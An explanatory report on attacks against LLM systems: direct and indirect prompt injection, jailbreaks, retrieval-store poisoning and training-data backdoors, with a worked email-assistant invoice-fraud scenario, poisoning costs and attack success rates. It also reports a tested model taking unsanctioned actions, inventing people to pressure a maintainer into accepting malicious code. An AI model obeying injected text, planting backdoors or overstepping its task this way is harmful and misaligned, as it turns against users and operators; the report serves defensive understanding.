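# Adversarial manipulation of LLM systems: inputs, poisoned data and control over behaviour

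## What an LLM system is made of and what an adversary can reach

Adversarial manipulation of a large language model (LLM) system is deliberate interference that makes the system serve an attacker's aim against the intent of the people who build, run or use it. An LLM is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies now build LLMs into search engines, coding tools, customer-service desks and office software. An attacker can manipulate the inputs the model reads while it works, poison the data it learns from, or control its behaviour directly by taking over the model itself or the instructions and stored notes that govern it.

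Few of these attacks involve only the model. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, define an LLM system as the whole deployed system, including one or more models, prompts, safety policies, retrieval components, memory stores, connections to tools, monitoring and the human operators. They define it this broadly because the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in a system that can write to a database.

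### The parts, in an email assistant

Suppose a firm gives its staff an email assistant. It reads an employee's mailbox, summarises new messages, searches the firm's documents, drafts replies and sends them on request.

The core of the assistant is the model's weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that are fixed during training and determine how the model responds to text. The firm almost certainly did not produce them. It either downloaded a model whose developer had released the weights openly, or it pays to send requests to a model on the developer's computers through an API (application programming interface, a channel by which one program calls another). The standard reference on adversarial attacks is a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues,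 2025). It points out that in generative AI different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application. The firm is therefore responsible for an assistant without having seen most of how it was made.

In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, much of it from the open internet. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters might need 11 trillion tokens. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller and more carefully chosen collection. In the pipeline behind InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, people first wrote examples of ideal answers for the model to imitate. People then compared pairs of answers, and the developers trained a separate reward model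 to predict those preferences. Finally, reinforcement learning pushed the language model towards answers that the reward model scored highly. This sort of fine-tuning produces most of a model's behaviour in conversation, including its refusal of harmful requests. The firm may fine-tune the model again, perhaps on old correspondence with customers, so that the drafts have the right tone.

Once the assistant is in service, its weights normally don't change, so information about today's mail reaches it through the context, which is all the text and other content the model reads when it produces an answer. The context usually begins with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the operator (here, the firm), such as to write in the house style and never to send a message without the employee's approval. The employee's request follows. The surrounding software may also search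 the firm's files and add passages that seem relevant, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Many assistants also have a memory, which looks like learning to the employee but doesn't change the weights. The software saves notes from one session, such as the employee's preference for short replies, and puts them back into the context in the next.

Tools connect the system to the outside world. The model only produces text, but the surrounding software recognises some of it, by its format, as a request to search the mailbox, open an attachment or send a message. The software carries out the request, often through another company's API, and adds the result to the context. The model then produces more text. A system that works in this loop, choosing actions and reading their results, is called an agent.

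Even a small job brings text from several sources into the context. The employee asks the assistant to tell a supplier when a delivery is due. The software assembles the system prompt, the saved notes and the request. The model generates a request for the supplier's latest message, then one for the delivery schedule in the firm's files, and the software fetches each. The model drafts a reply, the employee approves it, and the software sends it. By then the context holds text written by the firm, the employee, the supplier, whoever keeps the schedule, and the model itself. The model receives all of it in a single stream, with no separate channel for instructions, and attacks through inputs exploit this weakness.

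### What an attacker can control

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative systems partly by what the attacker can control. They list four capabilities, and each has a clear counterpart in the email assistant.

| Capability | What the attacker can change | In the email assistant | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query access | The requests that the attacker personally sends to the model | An employee words a request so as to get round the assistant's restrictions | Inputs |
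| Resource control | Documents, web pages or messages that the model will read later | An outsider sends the employee an email containing instructions for the assistant | Inputs |
| Training data control | Part of the data from which the model learns | Someone plants text on websites that the developer collects, or in the letters the firm uses for fine-tuning | Poisoned training data |
| Model control | The model's parameters | Someone publishes an altered copy of an open model, and the firm installs it | Direct control |

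The capabilities differ considerably in how hard they are to obtain. Resource control requires privileged access when the resource is a company's internal files, but anyone who knows a mailbox's address can send content to it. Query access is nearly as easy to get when a model is sold publicly, though the level of access varies. Some services let customers adjust how randomly the model picks its words, or return the probabilities behind each choice, and both give an attacker more to work with than the answer alone.

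Model control depends largely on how the developer released the model. Anyone can alter the parameters of an openly released model, and some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning through an API, which Vassilev and colleagues also count as model control. An altered copy is enough for a person who wants a model that no longer refuses. But altering one copy does not change anyone else's, so an attacker who wants to harm the firm's employees still has to get the altered copy into the firm's assistant.

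Query access and resource control both fall under inputs because each lets an attacker supply text that the model reads. With query access, the attacker is the user, and the attack defeats the intent of the developer or operator. The typical case is a jailbreak, in which a user's input gets a model to produce output it was trained or configured to refuse. With resource control, the attacker is a third party, and the user is often the victim. The typical case is indirect prompt injection, in which the model reads content on someone else's behalf and follows instructions contained in it.

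An attacker's knowledge of a system is separate from their ability to change it. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box if it assumes full knowledge of the system, including the weights, black-box if it assumes little or no knowledge beyond the ability to send queries, and grey-box if it falls in between. A researcher can inspect every parameter of a downloaded model, while the supplier who writes to the employee may not know which model reads the mail. White-box results are therefore better evidence of the worst case than of what an outsider who can only send email is likely to achieve.

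### What an attacker wants

The taxonomy also sorts attacks by objective. Three of the four objectives come from ordinary computer security, and Vassilev and colleagues use the same three for older predictive systems, such as image classifiers.

- An availability attack disrupts other people's timely and consistent access to the system. A message could set the email assistant a long, pointless task before it answers, or persuade it that it may not use its search tool.
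- An integrity attack makes the system perform badly at its intended job and produce output that suits the attacker. The assistant might give a false summary of a contract, or recommend a fraudulent service.
- A privacy attack gains unauthorised access to restricted information, which may be the training data, details of the model itself, or anything the model can read while it works. The taxonomy's own example is an email client whose model forwards certain messages to an inbox that the attacker controls.
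- Misuse enablement circumvents technical restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. An employee might get the assistant to write something that the developer trained it to refuse.

Misuse is the category of attack added for generative systems. As developers began to restrict what their models would produce, adversaries began to target the restrictions themselves.

A single attack can serve more than one objective. Vassilev and colleagues describe a malicious email that instructs the model reading it to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list. This is an integrity violation because the assistant has stopped doing its job. Each new email could also carry an instruction to leak data from the recipient's mailbox.

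An adversary's objective also does not reveal the capability behind it. In the case of misuse, a user with only query access may find a jailbreak. An attacker who can influence the training data may plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, and the trigger can then work as a jailbreak for any request. Someone with model control may fine-tune the refusals away. All three get the same forbidden text, but filtering incoming messages would not affect the fine-tuned copy, and vetting the training data would not stop the ordinary jailbreak. The means of entry is therefore more useful to a defender than the objective, and the three routes are based on it. Other schemes, such as those of the security organisations OWASP and MITRE, divide the field differently.

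### Where one route stops and the next begins

"Poisoning" causes the most confusion. Natanzi and Tang observe that the word alone is insufficient because people apply it to pre-training data, fine-tuning data, retrieval collections, tool descriptions and memory. If someone slips a false document into the firm's files and the assistant later retrieves it, many papers call this knowledge-base poisoning. But no training has taken place, and the model reads the document as it reads an email, so Vassilev and colleagues classify the technique as indirect prompt injection. In this report, it is an attack through inputs, and data poisoning means tampering with training data.

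Fine-tuning is another case where control of data and control of the model overlap, because it trains on data and changes the parameters. It is best classified by who runs it. A person who uploads data to a fine-tuning service and orders the run controls the model. Someone who corrupts the letters that the firm will use for its own fine-tuning controls data, and has to hope that the firm goes ahead and that the effect survives.

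The three routes differ from NIST's taxonomy on direct control. The taxonomy's category of model control covers only the parameters, whereas direct control also includes the system's standing instructions and its memory. Someone who can rewrite the email assistant's system prompt does not need to change the weights, because one added line could make the assistant copy every employee's outgoing messages to an outside address until somebody noticed.

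The wider definition separates the system prompt and saved notes from inputs, although one could fairly object that both are text in the context, which the model reads much as it reads an email. The system prompt carries the operator's authority, whereas an email has to trick the model into granting it that authority. Both the prompt and the notes also return in session after session without further effort by the attacker. The means of access differ too, since an attacker usually reaches a system prompt by breaking into the operator's computers or by working for the operator. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to conventional cybersecurity. Natanzi and Tang come closer to the wider view, because their list of attackers includes the insider or operator with privileged access to prompts, data stores and deployment settings. Memory is the hardest to separate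 from inputs, because an email that the assistant reads today may cause it to save a note that steers it next month, so that an attack made through inputs ends in direct control.

"Control over behaviour" can mean a method of attack, in which the attacker changes the model, its instructions or its memory and so decides how it will act. It can also mean the result every attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues use the second sense when they write that data poisoning could lead to "attackers controlling model behavior" through a backdoor. A stranger whose email makes the assistant forward an invoice has also controlled its behaviour in the second sense, but only for one task and without changing anything that lasts. Someone who rewrites the system prompt has control in the first sense. As the name of a route of attack, the phrase has only the first sense here, because the second would also cover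 attacks through inputs and poisoned data.

### Where the category ends

Adversarial manipulation requires an adversary who makes the system do something its builders, operators or users did not intend. Many harms involving LLM systems don't qualify, either because there is no adversary or because the system behaves as intended.

An agent's error can look exactly like an attack from the outside. In February 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, then watched it quickly delete messages from her inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* put the loss at hundreds of emails. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction, when software condenses a long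 context to make room. A hostile email might have caused the same deletions, but nobody had interfered here. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy, from their taxonomy.

Harmful use also falls outside the category if the model simply complies. Reuters journalists asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, for a phishing email aimed at elderly people. According to the Reuters report republished by Carrier Management (2025), Grok wrote it and, without prodding, suggested making the pitch more urgent. Such an email could do real damage, but the journalists did not circumvent any restriction to get it. If Grok had refused and they had then disguised the request until it complied, the same email would have been the product of a jailbreak. The boundary therefore depends partly on what the developer chose to restrict, which is awkward because a model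 with no safeguards can never be jailbroken.

A model may also misbehave with no attacker present. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several of them a hacking exercise with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in UK AISI's *Incident Report*, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project by inventing people to pressure its maintainer. No outsider had steered the model, which was pursuing its assigned task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often kept attacking, even in versions where, when asked separately, it said the attack would harm real people.

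## Attacks through inputs

An attacker who works through inputs needs only to get text into the model's context. That text can have a large effect because of how the model processes its context.

### One sequence of tokens

*AutoPI* (2026), which presents an automated tool for testing agents, writes the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩. Here s is the system prompt, u is the user's message, and d is the data: retrieved documents, web pages, tool results, messages from other agents and memory. The notation suggests three compartments, but by the time the model runs there are none. The software joins the three parts into one string, cuts the string into tokens and converts each token into a list of numbers. As these lists pass through the layers of the network, each position can draw on every earlier position. At the end the network produces a probability for every possible next token:

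P(next token | all tokens so far)

The software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. The network applies the same arithmetic to an operator's rule against sending mail without approval as it does to a sentence in a stranger's email.

Developers put special tokens at the boundaries between parts of the input, such as where the system prompt ends and the user's turn begins. They also train the model to give the operator's text more weight than the user's, and the user's more than a web page's. This works most of the time, but the markers are themselves tokens in the sequence, and the ranking is a statistical tendency the model learned from examples. An operating system uses separate code to check permissions before opening a file, so the wording of the request doesn't affect the result. The model has no such check, so the wording of an email can shift the probabilities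 enough to change what the assistant writes.

The software can't delete everything that looks like an instruction, because business mail is full of instructions. A supplier's request to confirm an order by Friday belongs in any good summary of the email. The employee might even tell the assistant to do whatever the supplier's latest email asks, which makes the supplier's instructions legitimate for that one task. Whether the assistant should follow an instruction depends on who wrote it and what the user wants done with it, and the text alone doesn't reliably show either.

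### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on websites. In both attacks, someone supplies data and the system treats it as an instruction. Suppose a website asks for a customer's name and pastes the answer into a database query written in SQL. If the customer types characters that the database interprets as the end of the name, the database may run whatever follows as a command.

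Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a query with a blank in it, and the database fixes the command's structure. The customer's text arrives separately and can only fill the blank, so the database never runs it as a command.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that it is dangerous for security professionals to assume that LLMs must have a remedy similar to the one for SQL injection. A database handles commands and values differently, so engineers can enforce the separation. An LLM only predicts the next token, and there may never be an equivalent fix.

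Prompt injection differs from SQL injection in other ways too. SQL has a strict grammar, so a given input either escapes from its blank or doesn't. A prompt injection works with some probability, so the same email can fail once and succeed later. Filters are also weaker against prompt injection, because an attacker can rephrase a request in natural language in endless ways. Finally, a database can store a name without interpreting it, but the email assistant is useful only if an email's content affects the summary, and it is difficult to allow this without also letting the content change the assistant's task.

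David C prefers an older idea from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. This fits the email assistant, which can search the firm's files when an outsider cannot. It also shifts attention from the planted text to the assistant's permissions. David C fears that as companies build LLMs into most of their applications, they will repeat the history of SQL injection. Researchers described that attack in the 1990s, but it peaked only around 2010, after websites had come to depend on SQL and few of them had protected themselves.

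### Who supplies the input and who is harmed

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and any harm usually falls on people outside the conversation, such as the recipients of a phishing email. Some jailbreaks present the request as fiction, some put it in another language or an encoding, and some add text that doesn't read as language. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used the weights of open models to search for strings of apparent nonsense that made the models comply when added to a harmful request. Many of the strings also worked on commercial models whose weights the researchers had never seen. An attacker who can only query a model can therefore develop attacks on it using another model's weights.

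Developers now often screen conversations with separate classifiers, which sometimes flag harmless requests by mistake. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It had also temporarily chosen a wider safety margin while it worked to reduce the classifiers' false positives.

Direct prompt injection also comes from the user, but it overrides the operator's instructions, and the operator is the usual victim. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* gives the example of a customer-support chatbot that an attacker tells to ignore its guidelines, query private data stores and send emails. These actions need not involve content that a developer would train a model to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. If the chatbot gives out another customer's address, the failure is that it obeyed someone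 who had no authority to request it.

Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro made the first systematic study of prompt injection in *Ignore Previous Prompt* (2022), using OpenAI's GPT-3. Applications at that time often consisted of a short instruction from the operator, such as to correct the grammar of a text, followed by the user's text. Perez and Ribeiro achieved two goals with simple handwritten inputs. In goal hijacking, the input replaces the operator's task with the attacker's, and in prompt leaking, it makes the model print the operator's instructions.

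Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection, the third-party case, in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Earlier work had mostly assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once a model reads web pages and email, anyone who can write a web page or an email can attack it. They tested applications they had built and Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Hidden text on that page could make the chatbot act against the user's interests, for example by trying to get personal details from them.

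The boundaries between these cases are not fully settled. OWASP treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection, though it notes that people often use the terms interchangeably. In the NIST taxonomy's index, Vassilev and colleagues list direct injection under all four of the attacker's objectives (availability, integrity, privacy and misuse), but indirect injection under only the first three. That is consistent with the difference in who is attacking, because misuse is something a user does with a system. A single input can also belong to more than one case, as when a planted email gets the assistant to write something its developer trained it to refuse.

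OWASP also recognises unintentional injection. In its example, a company puts an instruction in a job description to catch applications written by AI. An applicant who is unaware of the instruction asks an LLM to improve a CV for the job, and the result reveals that the applicant used AI. This is better described as an indirect prompt injection with a sympathetic motive, because the company intended the injection, even though the applicant did not, and its instruction made the applicant's model work against the applicant.

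### An injection through the email assistant

Suppose that a fraudster wants the firm with the email assistant to pay a supplier's next invoice into the wrong bank account.

The fraudster writes an email that looks like a routine notice about deliveries, adds a passage meant for any AI model that reads the message, and sends it to an employee. OWASP notes that such an injection can work even if humans can't perceive it, as long as the model processes it.

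The hidden passage reaches the model only when the employee makes a request that brings the message into the context, such as asking for a summary of the week's mail from suppliers. The assistant's search then returns the fraudster's email along with the genuine ones. Software often converts messages to plain text at this stage, which removes the colours and font sizes that hid the passage from human readers. It may also label the results as untrusted before adding them to the context.

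The model now generates the summary token by token, and each token depends on everything before it, including the planted passage. With a well-trained model, the passage usually has no effect, or the summary includes a note that one message contains suspicious text. If the attack works, the summary leaves out the fraudster's instruction but includes the false claim that the supplier has changed banks, with a new account number, in the same even tone as the true items around it.

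This last point makes the attack hard to notice. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* observes that users tend to see only an agent's final response, so they may not notice an attack that leaves no clue there. An employee who opened the original message might wonder why a delivery notice had led to a change of bank, but people use a summary so that they don't have to open the messages.

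The fraud could succeed only if the search returned the message, the model followed the passage, and the employee believed the summary. The fraudster could influence each of these steps but could not control any of them, so the success rate of injections in a laboratory does not measure how often fraud succeeds.

This attack changed only words on a screen, but text alone can leak data. In one scenario OWASP describes, hidden instructions on a web page cause a model to include an image link in its summary, and the link sends the user's private conversation to an address the attacker chose. OWASP also cites a real vulnerability of this general kind, catalogued in 2024 as CVE-2024-5184, which let attackers inject prompts into an LLM-powered email assistant, access sensitive information and manipulate the content of emails.

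### Images and sound

Many current models accept pictures and audio as well as text. In a common design, a separate network converts the picture or recording into lists of numbers like those that represent text tokens, and the software places them in the same sequence as the text. Pictures and audio therefore also lack a boundary between instructions and data. An attacker can put a written instruction in a picture, perhaps too faint for a person to notice, and a filter that inspects only text will not catch it.

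An attacker can embed an instruction in an image or recording without writing it out. In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023), Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues made small, calculated changes to images and recordings. When a user asked an innocent question about an altered file, the model produced the attacker's text or followed the attacker's instruction. This is a white-box result, because the researchers worked with open models and needed their weights to calculate the changes.

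### Poisoning a retrieval store

In knowledge-base poisoning, an attacker adds documents to a store that many people search, such as a firm's internal wiki. The planted text can affect everyone whose question brings it up, whereas an email usually reaches one mailbox. Despite its name, knowledge-base poisoning is an attack through inputs rather than training data.

The best-known early demonstration is *PoisonedRAG* (2024), by Wei Zou, Runpeng Geng and colleagues. The attacker picks a question that users are likely to ask and a false answer for the system to give. The text the attacker plants must be among the passages the system retrieves for that question, and it must lead the model to give the false answer.

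The first condition depends on how retrieval works. The software converts the question and each document into embeddings, lists of numbers that roughly represent what a text is about. It then fetches the few documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The other documents don't affect the answer, however many there are. Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each chosen question in databases of millions, and the system gave the attacker's answer about 90% of the time. The system retrieved only five passages per question by default, so the planted texts could make up most or all of the retrieved text.

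These results came from the models of 2023 and early 2024 and are no guide to current rates. The mechanism has not changed, however, and the usual account of prompt injection does not fully cover it. A planted document can simply state a falsehood, with no command for the model to obey. Even a perfect separation of instructions and data would not help, since the model would be using the document as data, as the designers intended. OWASP describes a variant closer to ordinary injection, in which an attacker adds malicious instructions to a document in the repository and a later query retrieves it.

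If the firm finds the planted documents and deletes them from its retrieval store, they will no longer influence the model's answers, whereas a falsehood learned from poisoned training data would remain in the model. But the planted documents are hard to find among millions of texts, because they may look like any other page and may affect only a handful of questions.

### How often current models give way

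To test a model's susceptibility, researchers need a task for the user, a goal for the attacker and a rule for deciding whether the attacker reached it. They report the result as an attack success rate. This can be the share of individual attempts that worked or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked, and the two can differ greatly.

In Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the success of injection attacks depended heavily on what the model was connected to. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a graphical interface with extended thinking on and no added safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a constrained coding environment, 200 attempts produced no successes, even without safeguards.

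If every attempt had the same independent chance of success p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

If every attempt had a 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 86% after ten attempts and close to 100% after 200. The reported figure is lower, so the attempts cannot all have had the same chance. The attack must have succeeded early in some scenarios and failed on every attempt in roughly a fifth of them. The percentages may also be based on few cases, since 11 out of 14 is 78.6% and 8 out of 14 is 57.1%.

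Even when an attacker gets many attempts, the published success rate may be the share of individual attacks that succeed rather than the chance that at least one does. In an earlier test of browser use, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker, one that changes its approach in response to results, 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 on its own and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards. Anthropic calculated these rates as percentages of all the attacks each model encountered, so the chance that at least one of the 100 attempts would succeed could be much higher than 1.4%.

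An attacker's ability to adapt matters as much as the number of attempts. Early benchmarks used a small, fixed set of handwritten injections, and *AutoPI* notes that most published attack success rates still come from such sets. A developer can train a model to ignore all of them, but a real attacker will write new ones. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which an attacking LLM sees how the target responded and changes its approach, while the target treats each message as new. When they scored only the attacker's first turn, the success rate was between 0% and 1%, so a test limited to that turn would have passed nearly every model.

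Later Claude models have done much better than Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, citing the system card, reported that attacks on browser agents running Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. This is real progress, but if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of those an attacker might try, the true success rate could still be a little over 2%. Fifteen attempts is also far fewer than 200. Opus 5.5 then performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every injection evaluation that Anthropic reported. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the system card of a more powerful successor in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

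OpenAI reports its results as robustness, the share of attacks that fail. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in October the company gave the model's robustness as 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. This means about one direct attack in 10,000 and one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. The gap is more informative than either number, because agents spend much of their time reading content from strangers. The percentages come without an attempt budget or any indication of whether the attacks adapted, so it would be a mistake to rank 97.13% against Anthropic's figures.

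In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's researchers tested adaptive attacks, using several automated methods that search for an effective injection, and reported results for non-adaptive attacks separately. An attack succeeded if it got the model to send the user's private information to the attacker through a tool. The evidence on Google's newer models is thinner and comes partly from PromptArmor, a security vendor with a product to sell. PromptArmor describes its *FrontierBreach* benchmark as the only known one to record successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmark's scenarios are long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and an attack succeeds if it causes a security breach such as data theft or ransomware. If this description is right, Gemini 4 Carbon is hard to attack, and its clean results on other benchmarks partly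 reflect easier tests.

Running the same test on every developer's model only partly solves the problem of comparison. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a Gray Swan test in which an automated attacker, Shade, inserts injections into 85 recorded sessions of coding and personal agents. The attack succeeds if the model accomplishes an assigned objective that is achievable in a single turn. However, Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude models, so its attacks may work better on some models than others. A session recorded with one model can also produce unexpected behaviour when testers replay it on another. In *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, published in October, Salbego (2026) takes up this difficulty in a study of 14 models that uses adaptive attacks and isolates one variable at a time.

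The fraudster with the planted email could make 200 attempts in private, because anyone can buy access to most commercial models, and then send the firm only the version that worked. Testing on the firm's own assistant would be harder, since an outsider rarely sees what the assistant wrote and a run of strange messages might attract attention. Human attackers with time and an incentive do find versions that work. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reported in March that attackers beat all 13 leading models at least once in a public competition run by Gray Swan.

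## Poisoned training data

Unlike a prompt injection, poisoned training data changes the model's weights, so it can affect any conversation, even after the attacker's text has disappeared from the web. But the attacker gives up some control. A fraudster who emails a prompt injection can send another the next day if the first fails, while someone who poisons training data has to act long before the model is finished, often never learns whether the developer collected the text, and cannot revise it afterwards.

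### Who can get data into each stage

Pre-training is the stage most open to outsiders, because developers collect much of its text from the public web and nobody can read it all. For years, researchers studying poisoning assumed that an attacker could change the dataset and studied only the effects. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and found two ways an outsider could change a dataset.

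Attackers can poison training data by buying expired web domains. Many large collections of captioned images list only the pictures' web addresses, so each user has to download the pictures again. If a domain's owner lets it lapse, a buyer can put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that control over 0.01% of either of two popular collections, LAION-400M and COYO-700M, would have cost $60. They also trained an image model on their own altered copy of LAION-400M. Changing 1,000 of its roughly 400 million pictures, well under 0.01%, made the model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of cases.

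The other way, more relevant to language models, is to edit Wikipedia just before a snapshot is taken. Volunteers often reverse vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, which preserve any bad edit that is live at that moment. Because the snapshots follow a predictable timetable, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's documents in the absence of other defences. They made no edits themselves, and they expected rate limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below that figure. They also looked for evidence that anyone had exploited expired domains to poison training data, and found none. Six of the image collections now come with cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that show whether a file has changed.

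Wikipedia is only a small part of pre-training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report that it supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open dataset. They estimated how much text an outsider could get into training data by posting public comments on ordinary web pages. The estimate multiplies three probabilities: that a crawled page has comments (3.4%), that an added comment remains when software extracts the page's text (71.9%), and that the page then passes the developer's filters for format, language and quality (5.5%).

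0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13% of attempts would therefore succeed. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. At a 0.13% success rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place that many. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and think automated posting could handle that volume.

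That estimate may make the attack look easier than it is. Graf and colleagues simulated the insertions on saved copies of pages and posted real comments only on their own test sites, so the estimate may not account for websites' protections against bots. It also relies on a single open filtering pipeline, and commercial developers may filter more or less strictly. The same analysis ruled out automated advertising as a way in, because text-based crawlers don't save the text of the adverts.

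Far fewer people can contribute to fine-tuning data, but each has more influence because the dataset is much smaller. They include the developer's staff, hired annotators and anyone who publishes a set of example answers that developers reuse. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, regard such data as usually private and safe, but Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, point out that developers often get it from third parties and cannot always verify it. The risk probably varies with the developer. A leading laboratory may vet its suppliers, while the firm with the email assistant might fine-tune on letters that any customer could have written. Someone with no such connection to the developer probably cannot add anything to the fine-tuning data.

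Attackers who do have a connection may not need to place much poisoned data. Sanderson and colleagues used a fine-tuning set of 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 trained the model to refuse harmful requests. They poisoned 90 of the refusal examples (2%) and got a backdoor that worked on more than 90% of harmful requests containing the trigger.

In preference training, an attacker who is one of the people comparing answers can reverse their choices whenever a trigger appears. This seems to require poisoning a larger share of the data. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr found in 2023 that poisoning less than about 5% of the comparisons failed to produce a backdoor that worked for harmful requests in general. Sanderson and colleagues found that the amount depends on the training method. When the comparisons were first used to train a reward model, reversing 5% of them had little effect by itself.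 In direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, 2% was enough for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. One annotator among hundreds could hardly supply 2% of the comparisons, but a contractor who delivers the whole dataset could poison that many.

### From general damage to hidden triggers

Some poisoning simply makes a model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained small language models on text with a varying corrupted share, ε, and compared each with a clean model of the same design. They measured perplexity, P, which is roughly a model's uncertainty about the next token of ordinary text, and defined the damage as

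Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1

The damage grew approximately as a power of ε, the amount of poison, but the exponent was not a whole number and varied with the model's size and the length of training. This is odd because Halder and colleagues also prove that if the training objective responds smoothly to the poison, damage near the best clean model should generally grow with the square of ε, so half the poison would do a quarter of the damage. They suggest that much of what a model learns comes from rare examples, and that a training process that learns more from rare examples is also more sensitive to poison. In the simplified regression problem they can solve exactly, this trade-off produces exponents below 2, so the damage shrinks more slowly than the square of ε as the attacker uses less poison. For real language models, the explanation is still a hypothesis.

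General damage to a model is a poor goal for an outsider. Halder and colleagues poisoned a larger share of the training data than backdoor studies do, and a developer who measures performance during training would probably notice the drop.

Poison aimed at a chosen topic is harder to notice, because the model can perform normally on everything else. Alexander Wan and colleagues showed in 2023 that 100 poisoned instruction examples could make a model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) cites another attack that raised the share of negative responses from 0% to 40% by poisoning 0.1% of the training data. The attacker does not need to do anything after training, because anyone who asks about the topic gets the slanted answer. Those users might also detect the slant.

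A developer can test a backdoored model extensively and see nothing wrong, as long as no test contains the trigger. But the trigger must later get into the model's input for the attack to work, so a backdoor often combines poisoned data with an attack through inputs. A backdoor can also cause general damage, by making the model produce nonsense whenever the trigger appears.

### 250 documents at every size

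Researchers used to describe the size of a poisoning attack mainly as a share of the training data. In 2024, Yiming Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker could plant a backdoor by poisoning 0.1% of the pre-training data. If the required share were fixed, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, far more than most outsiders could insert.

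Souly and colleagues tested this assumption in October 2025, in what were then the largest experiments on pre-training poisoning. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, giving larger models more text, as developers do. They mixed a fixed number of poisoned documents into the clean text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. The backdoor did not work reliably with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked about equally well at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

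The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the poisoned share of the training data was therefore

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

This is one token in about 620,000. In a training set of 6 billion tokens, the same documents make up 0.007%. If the attack needed that share of every training set, the attacker would have to place about 10,800 documents in the largest one instead of 250.

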